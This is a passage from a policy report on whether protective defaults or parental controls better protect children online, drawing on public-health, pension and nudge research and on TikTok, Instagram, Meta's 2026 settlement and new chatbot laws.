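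Haddon's successors distinguish active protection, which people have to keep up, from passive protection, which works without their effort. *Pedestrian Injury and Human Behaviour* classes education and the enforcement of road rules as active, and changes to the road as passive. A speed hump, for example, slows the car even when a boy forgets his road-safety lesson and doesn't look.

### Bottle caps, window guards and toothbrushes

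Child-resistant caps are an example of passive protection. The United States began requiring them on many medicines and household chemicals in the 1970s. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US product safety agency, estimated in 1996 that the caps had reduced deaths among children under five from swallowing prescription drugs by 45%, preventing about 460 deaths between 1974 and 1992. The estimate covers the whole country, so it doesn't show whether poorer children benefited more.

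Child-resistant caps still depend on adults, who have to close the bottle properly every time. American customers can also ask the pharmacist for an ordinary cap. A grandmother with arthritis may well do that, and then the cap won't protect her grandson when he visits.

Window guards need somebody to install them. In the early 1970s New York City's health department ran a programme called Children Can't Fly, which combined publicity and home visits with free guards for families in high-risk areas. Charlotte Spiegel and Francis Lindaman reported in 1977 that falls from windows in the Bronx had halved in two years. Because families got the advice and the guards together, we can't tell from this result how much of the drop was due to the guards alone. The city then required landlords to provide guards in any flat where a child aged ten or under lived. Tenants no longer had to buy or install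 the guards themselves, though they might still have to press a landlord who didn't comply.

Protection is called "passive" when the family doesn't have to act, but someone else usually has to do a lot. *Development and application of the Demands for Population Health Interventions (Depth) framework* counts the actions a health measure requires of organisations as well as individuals.

Efforts to prevent tooth decay in children show why it matters who does the work. *Caries Preventive Interventions and Oral Health Inequalities* lists fluoridated water and daily supervised toothbrushing at nursery school among the measures that may narrow the gap in tooth decay between richer and poorer children. Brushing takes an adult's effort every day, but nursery staff supply it, so a child whose mother leaves for work at six gets the same two minutes of brushing as everyone else. The paper lists one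 programme that combined fluoride, education and toothbrushing among the measures that may widen the gap.

### When advice helps better-off people more

A health measure widens the gap between rich and poor if the rich benefit more from it. Public-health researchers call the result an intervention-generated inequality. *What types of interventions generate inequalities?*, by Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues, gathered results from 12 systematic reviews to find out which measures cause it. The table shows some of these results.

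| Measure | Gap between richer and poorer groups | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Media campaigns against smoking | Wider | 18 studies |
| Workplace smoking bans | Wider | 6 studies |
| National media campaign on folic acid | Wider | 1 study |
| Free folic acid supplements | Narrower | 1 study |
| Higher tobacco prices | Narrower by income and occupation, wider by education | At least 5 studies |
| Home-safety education for parents | No difference in 13 analyses, narrower in 3 | Number of studies unclear |

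The results for media campaigns and free supplements fit the idea that poorer households benefit less when protection takes effort. Smoking bans fit it less well, since a ban applies to workers whether or not they choose it. Perhaps quitting still takes effort, and better-off smokers found it easier.

Home-safety education is an even more awkward case because it is the closest thing in the table to telling parents how to supervise a chatbot, yet it didn't favour better-off families at all. One possible reason is that several of the programmes also gave families safety equipment. Advice about stair gates, for example, may work equally well for richer and poorer families if they are also given a gate.

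Adams, Mytton and colleagues (2016), in *Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable*, explain how measures that require effort could produce a gap between richer and poorer households. They use "agency" to mean the personal resources, such as time, money and understanding, that someone must use to benefit from a measure. A leaflet about folic acid helps a woman who is trying to conceive only if she sees, reads and understands it, then buys the supplements and takes them. If millers add folic acid to flour, she only has to keep eating bread. Some women drop out at each step, so small differences between groups can compound from one step to the next.

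The same arithmetic applies to parental controls. Suppose a parent has to hear about the controls, open an account, send an invitation, persuade the teenager to accept it and choose the settings. If 90% of better-resourced families and 80% of lower-resourced families manage each step, 59% of the first group and 33% of the second will finish. With one step, the figures would be 90% and 80%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that a family that manages one step is no more likely than others in its group to manage the next. If the same families failed at each step, the gap would be smaller.

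Governments nevertheless tend to prefer advice. *Is Obesity Policy in England Fit for Purpose?* classified 312 policies from 1992 to 2020 and found that 43% relied heavily on individual effort and 19% required little. Adams and colleagues suggest that politicians think the public will resent measures that seem to limit choice. They point out that England's ban on smoking in public places became more popular after it took effect.

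### How strong is the public-health evidence?

The evidence that requiring effort from people widens gaps between richer and poorer households is suggestive but thin. Lorenc and colleagues call their conclusion tentative. They searched only one database and the references of one earlier review, found no data for many kinds of measure, and mostly had results on behaviour rather than health. Adams and colleagues present an argument with some supporting evidence, and the dropout rates in their folic acid diagram are hypothetical.

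Hayre, Canning and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a larger and more recent review, *Public health policies and interventions to address health inequities in high-income countries*. They examined 35 systematic reviews and concluded that measures requiring little effort narrowed gaps most consistently. The only measures they found to widen gaps required a lot of effort, though most high-effort measures did not widen them. Advice can even reach poorer families better. For example, programmes that taught parents how to put babies to sleep safely, often through home visits, had higher uptake among low-income families.

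One reason to be careful about applying this conclusion to AI is that many of the low-effort measures, such as cash payments and housing vouchers, went only to people on low incomes. If they worked at all, they would tend to narrow the gap, because richer people didn't get them. A chatbot default applies to every teenager, so it doesn't have this advantage.

The review's evidence on smoking also supports its conclusion less clearly. Smoking bans in public places cut children's exposure to smoke at home by 28%, but only one of the underlying studies compared social groups. It found a benefit only for children in higher-skilled households, so this low-effort measure appears to have widened a gap. Hayre and colleagues rated only three of their 35 included reviews as high quality, and most of the underlying studies were not randomised. An earlier review of 29 reviews, *The effects of public health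 policies on health inequalities in high-income countries*, found that food subsidies and immunisation programmes reduced inequalities, but that some other policies appeared to increase them.

Good design can reduce the effort a measure takes. In the research Hayre and colleagues examined, a simple food label called Nutri-Score improved choices most among disadvantaged shoppers, while more complicated labels sometimes led low-income men to choose worse food. Shoppers still have to read the simple label, so a parental control that also takes some effort, but has one clear switch, might reach many families that a menu of eleven settings does not.

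### Why people keep defaults

A default is less forceful than a speed hump, because someone can change it. It works only if most people don't. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, describe three possible reasons why people keep defaults:

- Keeping the default takes less effort than changing it.
- People may read the default as a recommendation from whoever chose it.
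- People may feel that they already have the default option, and giving something up tends to feel worse than never having had it. Psychologists call this loss aversion.

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out choices, covering 73,675 participants. Where the choice was yes or no, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points. Results varied widely, and the default had a clear positive effect in 46 comparisons, no clear effect in ten, and a negative effect in two.

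Two assistants rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each of the three reasons. Defaults worked better when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. Effort made no clear difference, but few of the studies made opting out difficult. Real rules sometimes do, as in Chile, where people could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card but later needed a notarised statement.

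These reasons apply differently to parents and teenagers. A father who finds a content filter already on may take it as expert advice and leave it on, but his daughter cares little about the company's advice if the filter is in her way. If she has been talking to a chatbot at midnight for a year, a new late-night cut-off takes away something she already has, so loss aversion makes her more likely to resist it. A child whose first account comes with the cut-off already on may mind it less.

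### Automatic pension enrolment

The best-known evidence on defaults and income comes from a large American health-care and insurance company. Its employees had to sign up for the company pension plan until April 1998, when the company began enrolling new employees automatically unless they refused. It put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a very safe investment with low returns. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after, when each group had worked there for 3 to 15 months.

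| Annual pay | In the plan when they had to sign up | In the plan when enrolled automatically | Automatically enrolled members still on the default rate and fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $20,000 | 12.5% | 79.5% | 89% |
| $30,000 to $39,999 | 42.2% | 88.9% | 67% |
| $50,000 to $59,999 | 61.6% | 92.8% | 42% |
| $80,000 or more | 68.3% | 94.2% | 36% |

Automatic enrolment cut the gap in membership between the lowest and highest earners from 56 percentage points to 15, and the gap between Black and white employees fell from 21 to 7. Nobody randomly assigned employees to the two systems, but the groups were similar and the change was very large, so it is hard to think of another explanation.

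If safety settings had the same pattern of uptake, and a safeguard halved the harm wherever it was active, the risk model would give the lower-paid group 42% more risk than the higher-paid group when people had to sign up, and 14% more when the safeguard was automatic. Both groups would also be safer with the automatic safeguard than with sign-up. However, a teenager may ask a parent to remove a default safeguard, whereas nobody at this company was trying to talk employees out of their pensions.

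The drawback, shown in the last column of the table, is that almost nine in ten of the lowest-paid members kept a contribution rate and fund that hardly anyone had picked when they had to choose. Even so, multiplying membership by the average contribution shows that savings among all employees paid under $20,000 rose from about 0.8% of pay to 2.7%. But the default probably led roughly 12% of all new employees to contribute 3% when they would otherwise have joined at a different rate, usually a higher one.

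Madrian and Shea simulated what would happen if people never changed their original choices. After 20 years, the average balance was about $69,000 with automatic enrolment and $142,000 under the old rules. People with small balances did better under automatic enrolment for about 18 years. The simulation was a worst case, because employees did gradually move off the default. A weak safety default could similarly leave families less protected if it persuaded careful parents that the company had already done enough.

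### Do defaults help people with less knowledge more?

We can't tell from one company's pension plan whether people on lower incomes follow defaults in general. Some scholars expected that they wouldn't, reasoning that poorer people have less freedom to change what they do. Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021) tested the question in several experiments in *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves all the options open, and a default is one example.

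In the first experiment, 825 Americans answered five questions about money, such as which of two credit card debts to pay off first. Sometimes the researchers preselected the correct answer, sometimes a wrong one, and sometimes none. People answered correctly 78% of the time when the correct answer was preselected, 71% when none was and 62% when a wrong one was. The effect of preselecting an answer was more than twice as large among people in the lower half for socioeconomic status, a combination of income, education and occupation.

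Knowledge seemed to explain most of this, because status made no clear difference once the researchers took account of financial knowledge and skill with numbers. In a later experiment with 287 people, including students at an elite business school, status made no difference, but defaults affected people with below-average financial knowledge more than five times as much as everyone else. A well-paid surgeon who has never opened a chatbot's settings may therefore depend on its defaults as much as a cleaner does.

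The pattern also appeared outside finance. In April 2020 the researchers asked 305 people what to do during the Covid-19 pandemic, such as how to disinfect surfaces. Good defaults raised the share of correct answers from 64% to 72%, and the effect was over four times larger among people of below-average status. A parent choosing settings for a real child may think harder than someone answering a survey. But in a separate survey of people whose employers had automatically enrolled them in a pension, those of lower status were more likely to say they had kept the default.

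People didn't notice how much the defaults affected them. In the first experiment, they predicted they would do about equally well with a good default (65%) and a bad one (64%). Parents may be just as unaware of how much a company's choices determine their own, so asking them whether they are happy with the settings is a poor way to find out whether the settings are right.

### Are the effects as large as they look?

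Nudge studies that find no effect often go unpublished because journals prefer striking results. In 2022 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed a large collection of nudge studies and found no clear evidence of an average effect after correcting for this publication bias. They were less certain about the group of nudges that includes defaults. When Jachimowicz and colleagues tested their own collection for missing studies, the results suggested that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. But they warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary as much as these did.

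Nudges also tend to do less when governments use them on a large scale. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos reported in 2022 that nudges in studies published in academic journals changed behaviour by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points in 126 trials by two American government nudge teams. They attributed much of the difference to publication bias. But most of the government trials changed letters and emails, so they are better evidence about reminders to parents than about defaults.

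The pension default applied only to new employees. Choi, Laibson and colleagues note that membership rose by 48 percentage points among them but only 11 points among all employees in the first 15 months. An AI company that switched on a protection only for new accounts would similarly miss most of its existing teenage users.

Time to think can weaken a default too. White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found that defaults had little or no advantage when people took longer to decide. A parent who clicks through a sign-up screen at the end of a shift will probably keep the default settings, but a bored teenager has all evening to find out how to turn them off. The research on defaults therefore applies better to settings that only a parent can change, such as some on Instagram, than to settings that a teenager can turn off.

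### Bad defaults stick too

The people who benefit most from a good default are also the least likely to change a bad one. In the experiments by Mrkva and colleagues, wrong defaults widened the gap between people with more and less knowledge. If families treat AI settings the same way, parents who know least about AI will be the most likely to leave on the ChatGPT setting that lets OpenAI train its models on their child's conversations.

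A protective default can also be wrong for some people. Suppose a grandmother shares a ChatGPT account with her grandson, and OpenAI concludes from his homework questions that the user is under 18. She then gets the teenage version when she asks about her own health. To lift the restrictions, she has to notice them, work out why they are there and prove her age. A software engineer might do that in ten minutes, but the grandmother may never find out that another version exists.

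A company could make every parent pick the settings before a child can use the product, rather than choosing for them. This would prevent families from ending up with a bad default. But a parent would have to understand the options on the spot, and a teenager who signs up alone could choose the settings himself.

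## How have protective defaults performed on social media?

Social media is probably a better guide than pensions to how defaults on AI products will work, because a teenager notices a protective default whenever it gets in the way, while an employee who joins a pension plan by default can forget about it. Most users kept the protective settings that TikTok and Instagram switched on for them, but there is much less evidence that the settings made teenagers safer.

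### TikTok's 60-minute limit

In March 2023 TikTok gave minors a default limit of 60 minutes a day, but a teenager who reaches it sees a prompt and can keep watching. Other time-management tools stayed off until a user turned them on. Chapman and Steinberg compare uptake of the tools between January 2024 and January 2025.

| TikTok tool | Default setting | Share of users with it active |
|---|---|---|
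| Daily limit reminder | On | 77% to 91% |
| Screen-time breaks | Off | About 1.5% |
| Sleep reminders | Off | 0.7% to 1.8% |

Depending on the survey, between 20% and 59% of users told TikTok they wanted more tools of this kind, so lack of interest doesn't explain the low figures. The share who knew that some existed was 37%, and an expert witness for the people suing TikTok counted seven steps to change the settings. The three tools do different things, so comparing them isn't a clean experiment, but such a wide gap is hard to explain without the default.

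These are TikTok's own figures, made public by an expert for the plaintiffs. They cover "users", which may include adults.

TikTok ran experiments on how much time its tools saved, and the lawsuits have revealed two results. One is a fall in minors' use of about 10 minutes a day on weekdays and 15 at weekends, or about 80 minutes a week. The other, from a complaint by the state of Kentucky, is much smaller. According to the Associated Press' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, prompts about the time limit cut teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The results may come from different tests, since the first covers the screen-time tools generally and the second only the time-limit prompt.

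In a message that Chapman and Steinberg quote from the Kentucky complaint, a TikTok executive also accepted a drop of up to 5% in time spent on the app among groups such as minors and excessive users. For the top tenth of 13- to 17-year-olds, who spent more than four hours a day on TikTok, 5% would be about 12 minutes. For the average user whom TikTok believed to be under 15, it would be about five minutes. A 10-minute fall would therefore have exceeded 5% unless the test covered unusually heavy users. The complaint also alleges that TikTok had a looser threshold, planning to "revisit the design" of the time limit if it reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%.

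*States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that TikTok judged the time limit partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." A TikTok spokesman replied that the complaint cherry-picked misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context. He added that the company had introduced default time limits voluntarily. The manager's message may not reflect company policy, but the result of an experiment is harder to dismiss as taken out of context.

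### Why high uptake had little effect

Uptake figures show whether a setting is on, but not what teenagers do when the prompt appears. In the Kentucky test, teenagers with a 60-minute limit still averaged 107 minutes a day. If everyone had stopped at 60, the average would have fallen by at least 48.5 minutes, but it fell by only about 3% of that.

The problem is that the child can override the default every day. At the 60-minute mark, a teenager has to either stop watching videos she enjoys or tap once to continue. The inertia that keeps people in a pension plan works against the protection here. TikTok's staff seem to have understood this, since one internal document said that minors lacked the "executive function" (roughly, self-control) to manage their screen time.

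Chapman and Steinberg cite an internal TikTok study in which 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the app's break videos. Allyn and colleagues report that an executive called the videos a good talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

If the Kentucky result is right and 77% to 91% of teenagers had the reminder on, it reduced teenagers' total time on TikTok by only a little over 1%. A parental control that halved a teenager's use would reduce the total by as much if just one teenager in 40 had it, so the reminder's high uptake doesn't make up for its small effect. The larger test result is more encouraging, since 80 minutes a week is a worthwhile reduction for a child who is short of sleep.

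A reminder may also work better in some homes than in others. A boy whose father is in the next room might put the phone down when the prompt appears because he expects a comment if he doesn't, while a boy who is alone until midnight doesn't have that reason to stop. TikTok's published results don't show whether this happens, but if it does, a default that the child can dismiss still partly depends on supervision. ChatGPT's break reminders have the same weakness, because a teenager can keep typing.

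European regulators could have asked for this evidence earlier. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to minors and take effective measures to reduce those risks. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that neither TikTok's risk assessment nor the audit of it addressed whether the time-management tools worked. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act.

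### What Instagram switches on for teenagers

Instagram's Teen Accounts, which Meta launched in September 2024, give parents more of the power to relax defaults. Meta enrols every user it believes is 13 to 17. The table shows who can relax the main settings, according to Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) and Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health*. Fairplay is a US group that campaigns for children's safety online.

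| Default | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Private account | Needs a parent's approval | Teenager can change it |
| Messages only from people the teenager follows or is connected to | Needs a parent's approval | Teenager can change it |
| Reminder to leave after 60 minutes | Needs a parent's approval | Teenager can change it |
| Muted notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Needs a parent's approval | Teenager can change it |
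| Content similar to a film rated suitable for ages 13 and over | Needs a parent's approval | Needs a parent's approval |

A parent who sets up supervision can also approve or refuse changes for a 16- or 17-year-old. Since April 2025, under-16s have also needed a parent's approval to broadcast live or turn off certain protections in private messages, according to PPC Land's *Meta's 13+ content shield goes global*.

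The 60-minute reminder is weaker than it appears in the table. A 14-year-old needs a parent to switch it off permanently, but Fairplay found that she can snooze it for the rest of the day. Much as on TikTok, she can do this every evening without a parent changing the setting.

Instagram has a time limit that teenagers can't dismiss, but only a supervising parent can set it. Teenagers who want the limit for themselves must first get an adult to supervise them. In March 2025, fewer than 1% of young US users had a supervising parent on Instagram, so almost all had only the reminder.

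### What the 97% figure means

Instagram (2025) announced that it had placed at least 54 million teenagers in Teen Accounts worldwide and that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds had chosen to keep the protections. According to a footnote on Meta's page about the lawsuits, the 97% figure covers only the United States.

A 14-year-old who wants a public account needs a parent's approval, so not all of the 97% chose to keep the settings. Some like them, some have parents who refused to change them, and some never asked. The figure for 16- and 17-year-olds would be better evidence of what teenagers want, because they can change most of the settings alone, but Meta's announcements give only the figure for younger teenagers.

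When Instagram began making new accounts private by default for under-16s in 2021, it said that eight in ten young people in its tests had accepted the private setting at sign-up. They could have chosen a public account without a parent's approval. The 2021 test covered one setting and the 97% covers a whole package, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but children seem more likely to keep a default when they can't remove it alone.

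This kind of default should suit families who can't supervise much, because a parent is involved only if the child asks to change it. But a tired parent may give in to a persistent child, or agree because they don't understand what a public account exposes the child to. Fairplay found that Instagram didn't warn parents or teenagers about the risks of going public when they opened that setting.

False ages are a bigger problem. Fairplay points out that if a ten-year-old signs up as a 13-year-old, Instagram will treat the child as an adult at 15. At 13, the same child would count as 16 and could loosen most settings without a parent. Meta uses AI to find teenagers who have given an adult's birth date, but the 97% can't include teenagers it has missed.

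Parents' approval of Teen Accounts is even weaker evidence. In Meta's survey, Ipsos showed parents a short description of the accounts' "built-in protections" before asking for their views. About a quarter of these parents either had a teenager who didn't use Instagram or weren't sure whether their teenager did.

### Outside tests of Instagram in 2025

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, tested Instagram's safety tools for the Fairplay report in March 2025. He tested them again in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. They set up accounts as teenagers, parents and adult strangers, then tried 47 of the 53 safety features that Meta listed on its website.

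The testers rated a feature red if it no longer existed or someone could bypass it in under three minutes, yellow if it worked with serious limitations, and green if it worked as described.

| Type of feature | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact and bullying | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Age checks and Teen Accounts | 4 | 3 | 1 |
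| Total | 30 | 9 | 8 |

Instagram's content filter missed much of what it was meant to catch, even though it was on by default at its strictest setting. Instagram recommended violent, sexual and self-harm material to the teenage test accounts. When testers misspelled a blocked search term, they often got the results that Instagram was supposed to hide. Unlike TikTok's time limit, the filter failed without anyone switching it off or dismissing it.

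Supervision didn't solve this problem. When the testers linked a parent's account to a teenager's, the parent's overview of the topics the teenager was seeing showed no sign of the harmful material. A parent who checked it every night would have been falsely reassured, so families with plenty of time and knowledge had little advantage here.

In March, adults could also send messages to teenagers who didn't follow them, four years after Meta announced that it would stop this. The block was working by the summer. Parents would have had little reason to suspect the fault. The fix reached every teenager without anyone in the family having to act, which is an advantage of protections that a company runs centrally.

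Daily Sabah reported that muting notifications at night generally seemed effective and that the requirement for parents to approve changes worked as advertised. Muting could matter a good deal, since a third of teenagers' Instagram sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. began with a notification, according to an internal presentation cited by Chapman and Steinberg. Muting could prevent at most that third, because some of those teenagers would have opened the app anyway.

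Meta said the report misrepresented the company's efforts on teen safety, according to TribLive. Cybersecurity for Democracy doesn't endorse legislation, but the other groups behind the report weren't neutral. They campaign for stricter regulation, and bereaved parents founded two of them. The report also doesn't estimate how often real teenagers come to harm. A handful of test accounts can show that a filter lets some content through, but can't establish how much of it an ordinary 14-year-old sees.

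### The 2026 tests

i24NEWS reports in *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* that a new centre run by the same two universities tested safety features on four platforms between December 2025 and June 2026, with support from the nonprofit Heat Initiative. The researchers asked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. Only 35 of 86 features passed both tests. Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* gives failure rates of 73% on Snapchat, 66% on Instagram, 55% on YouTube and 50% on TikTok.

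Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* breaks down the 51 failures. Nine features never appeared, even when the testers followed the company's instructions. Another 34 didn't work or were easy to bypass, and the remaining eight worked but were too hard for a child to find or set up. Only one in three tools against compulsive use passed.

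These results can't show whether Instagram improved after 2025, because the researchers tested 29 features instead of 47, left out parental controls and used different criteria. But they confirmed that adults couldn't start a conversation with a child who didn't follow them. A child could still message an adult stranger, who could then reply freely. Meta told Duffy this was intentional, because a teenager who sends a message wants to make contact.

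Meta called the report "fundamentally flawed". It argued that some features may have been missing only because nothing happened that should have triggered them, which is a fair objection to a test that looks for warning screens. Meta also said that teenagers with Teen Accounts see less sensitive content, experience less unwanted contact and spend less time on Instagram at night. Those are the right outcomes to measure, but Meta gave no figures for them.

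Laura Edelson, the computer scientist who led the research, said its main lesson was that making the safest experience the default works very well. The examples support her. Instagram's private accounts passed, as did TikTok's version for under-13s, which has no messaging or search. The overall scores are weaker evidence because both sets of tests marked features down if users had to find them and switch them on, so defaults were bound to score better whether or not they protected users more. In 2025, a tool that worked perfectly could get no better than yellow if it was off by default.

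### What companies changed under Britain's Children's Code

Britain required protective defaults earlier than most countries. Its Children's Code, which took full effect in September 2021, requires online services that children are likely to use to set privacy to high and location tracking to off by default, unless they have a compelling reason not to. That summer, Instagram began making accounts private by default for new users under 16. For 13- to 17-year-olds, YouTube turned autoplay off by default and turned break and bedtime reminders on.

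Steve Wood, a former UK deputy information commissioner, later counted 128 changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap made to children's safety and privacy between 2017 and 2024. The companies made more changes in 2021 than in any other year, which suggests that the Code had some influence. But they introduced many of them in other countries too and were facing pressure from several governments, so it's hard to say how many Britain caused.

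A list of changes also doesn't show whether children were better off. Turning off autoplay might have given teenagers an extra half hour of sleep or just made them tap the screen more often. Meta had a good opportunity to measure the effect of its 2021 default. Because the default applied to new accounts, Meta could have compared teenagers who joined just before the change with those who joined just after, as economists did with Romanian families on either side of the voucher cutoff. If the later group received fewer messages from strangers, the default would be the likely reason.

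More recent British evidence is discouraging, though it doesn't directly test the Code because it concerns harmful content more than privacy. Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, asked secondary school pupils who had seen harmful content where they came across it. TikTok was the most common answer, at 53%, and 34% named Instagram, though these shares partly reflect each app's popularity. In *Tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children*, Ofcom concluded from a lack of tangible improvements that companies had not yet made changes on the scale required.

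### Have defaults helped poorer children more?

The platforms have shown that far more people have a protection when it is on by default. But TikTok's uptake rates, Meta's 97% and the outside tests all leave out household income, so the idea that defaults narrow the gap between richer and poorer children on social media is an inference from other fields, such as pensions and public health.

Very high uptake limits how unequal it can be. If every 13- to 15-year-old who left Instagram's protections came from the poorest quarter of families, 88% of that quarter would still have them. Assuming the protections halved the risk wherever they were active, risk in the model would then be 0.56 for the poorest quarter and 0.50 for everyone else. The poorest quarter would still be much safer than with a parental control that hardly anyone used. At TikTok's 77% uptake, however, as few as 8% of the poorest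 quarter could have the reminder on.

Even if each group used a protection at the same rate, it might help one group more than another. A firm time limit could help poorer teenagers more, because they are more likely to be online almost constantly. If one girl spends two hours a day on an app and another spends four, a one-hour limit cuts the first girl's use by one hour and the second's by three. A reminder wouldn't reduce either girl's use if both dismissed it. But the limit may also cost the second girl something she values, such as her main contact with friends, so she wouldn't necessarily be better off.

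Tech Policy Press' *What Meta's US Settlement on Child Safety Means for Europe* reports that Meta has agreed to default limits on teenagers' daily use. The settlement was still awaiting court approval when the article was published. If the limits take effect, Meta could test their effects by comparing changes in time on its platforms, sleep and unwanted contact among teenagers in richer and poorer neighbourhoods.

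## Should the law rely on parents or on defaults?

Instagram and TikTok chose most of their own defaults for teenagers and could have weakened them at any time. In 2026 an American court and California began to set some defaults by law, while other new laws gave parents more to decide. One way to compare these rules is by what each does for a 14-year-old whose parent never hears about it.

### Rules by who has to act

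| Rule | Status | Who has to act | If the parent does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| State app-store laws | Passed in several states by July 2026 | Parent | The child can't download the app |
| California's chatbot law, SB 1119 | Signed 10 September 2026 | Company, then the parent after an alert | Time limits apply, but nobody at home responds to an alert |
| Meta's settlement with US states | Approved 26 August 2026 | Company | Time limits and a night-time block stay on |
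| California's social media law, AB 1709 | Signed 10 September 2026 | Company | A child under 16 gets no "addictive" features, or no account |
| Australia's minimum age for social media | In force since December 2025 | Company | A child under 16 gets no account |

California's new chatbot law places most of the duties on companies. It will limit how long minors can talk to chatbots and require companies to build in mental-health resources (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It adds to a law from the year before, which CalMatters (2025) described as among the first of its kind. Under that earlier law, companies must watch for signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to help and remind children to take breaks. The reminder must appear at least once every three hours, according to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary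 Committee, so a child who talks to a chatbot for two and a half hours might never see one.

The new law also requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. ChatGPT's existing alerts go only to parents who have linked an account. Unless companies find another way to learn who a teenager's parents are, the requirement will do little for parents who haven't linked one.

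App-store laws are meant to put parents in charge, but they also work as a very strict default. The store checks the user's age and refuses a minor's download until a parent approves it. If a parent does nothing, the child is safe from the app but can't use it, even for maths homework. *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* (Burtell and Thayer, 2026) reports that several states have passed such laws and calls on Congress to pass a federal one.

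In Australia, parents can't give a child under 16 permission to have a social media account. Meta said in August 2026 that it had removed access to 756,000 Australian accounts that it judged to belong to under-16s, according to PPC Land (2026). Some children have several accounts, so fewer children than that may have been affected. The figure also doesn't show how many under-16s Meta missed.

The European Union relies on broader duties. In July 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations made Instagram and Facebook addictive, in breach of the Digital Services Act. If it confirms this view, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. e-Enfance (2026), a French child-protection association, wants the protections that Meta agreed to in the United States extended across Europe.

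### What Meta agreed to

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved Meta's American agreement on 26 August 2026, the day she received it, according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). The agreement ended a trial that had begun eight days earlier. Meta denied liability. The agreement covers 51 states and territories, but not Florida, New Mexico or Texas.

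The main limits appear in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). They become stricter if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube all adopt similar limits.

| Default for 13- to 17-year-olds | At first | If the other companies join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook | One hour on each, two hours in total |
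| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Muted notifications | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days | The same |

Meta has until late February 2027 to introduce most of this, so in early December 2026 there were no results to measure. Messages don't count towards the two-hour limit and still work at night, which Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) says is to let teenagers stay in touch with friends and family. Videos of at least 22 minutes don't count either.

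The daily limit is much firmer than TikTok's 60-minute prompt, which users can dismiss with a tap, because a teenager can't lift the limit alone. The night-time block is less impressive, because it starts just after teenagers' busiest weekday hours on Instagram, 9 p.m. to midnight. Meta's block would cover two of those three hours if the other companies joined. The curfew in the British pilots began at 9 p.m.

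Time limits also don't change what teenagers see, so in the risk model they reduce exposure but not hazard. A limit doesn't protect a teenager who sees self-harm videos in her first ten minutes. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta employee who tested Instagram's safety tools, told Fortune (2026) that two hours a day of something harmful is still harmful, and that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". The agreement commits Meta to keeping its existing content filter, but in outside tests that filter missed much of what it should have caught.

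Teenagers may move to another app, as many did in one of the British pilots. Meta says the same in its appeal to TikTok and YouTube to adopt the limits. It is probably right, though it has an interest in its competitors losing teenage users too.

The states also have a financial reason to want the other companies to join. They will receive about $11.7 billion over ten years regardless, and about $5 billion more if the competitors adopt similar rules and some of them also pay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a US digital rights group, objects that this rewards states for spreading age checks across the internet.

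An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and must publish a summary of each annual report. The auditor will see how well the age checks work and how teenagers respond to prompts to take a break. Outside testers must check the accuracy of the age checks across age, race, gender and disability. Income isn't on that list, so the auditor could find that the limits work well overall without anyone learning whether they work in poor neighbourhoods.

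### When a parent can say yes

At the hearing, the judge asked how the restrictions would work for teenagers whose parents were unwilling or unable to monitor them. The limits stay on if a parent does nothing, but the outcome is less certain once the teenager asks for more time.

To relax a limit, a parent has to link accounts through Instagram's supervision tool, which hardly any families were using in 2025. This will give teenagers a reason to want supervision, which they never had much of before. A boy who wants a third hour may send his mother the invitation himself and talk her through the menus. Uptake of supervision could therefore rise a lot without more parents keeping watch.

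Once the accounts are linked, the parent chooses whether a change lasts for today, a week, 30 days or until she changes it back. The cautious choice takes the most work, because a mother who allows extra time one day at a time could be answering requests every evening, including while she is at work. Choosing "until changed back" ends the requests for good. Her son can ask her for looser settings even though Meta may not recommend them to her.

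Whether this leaves a gap between richer and poorer families depends on how they differ. The table uses invented figures, in which 40% of teenagers in each group ask for the limit to be lifted, and the limit halves the risk wherever it stays on.

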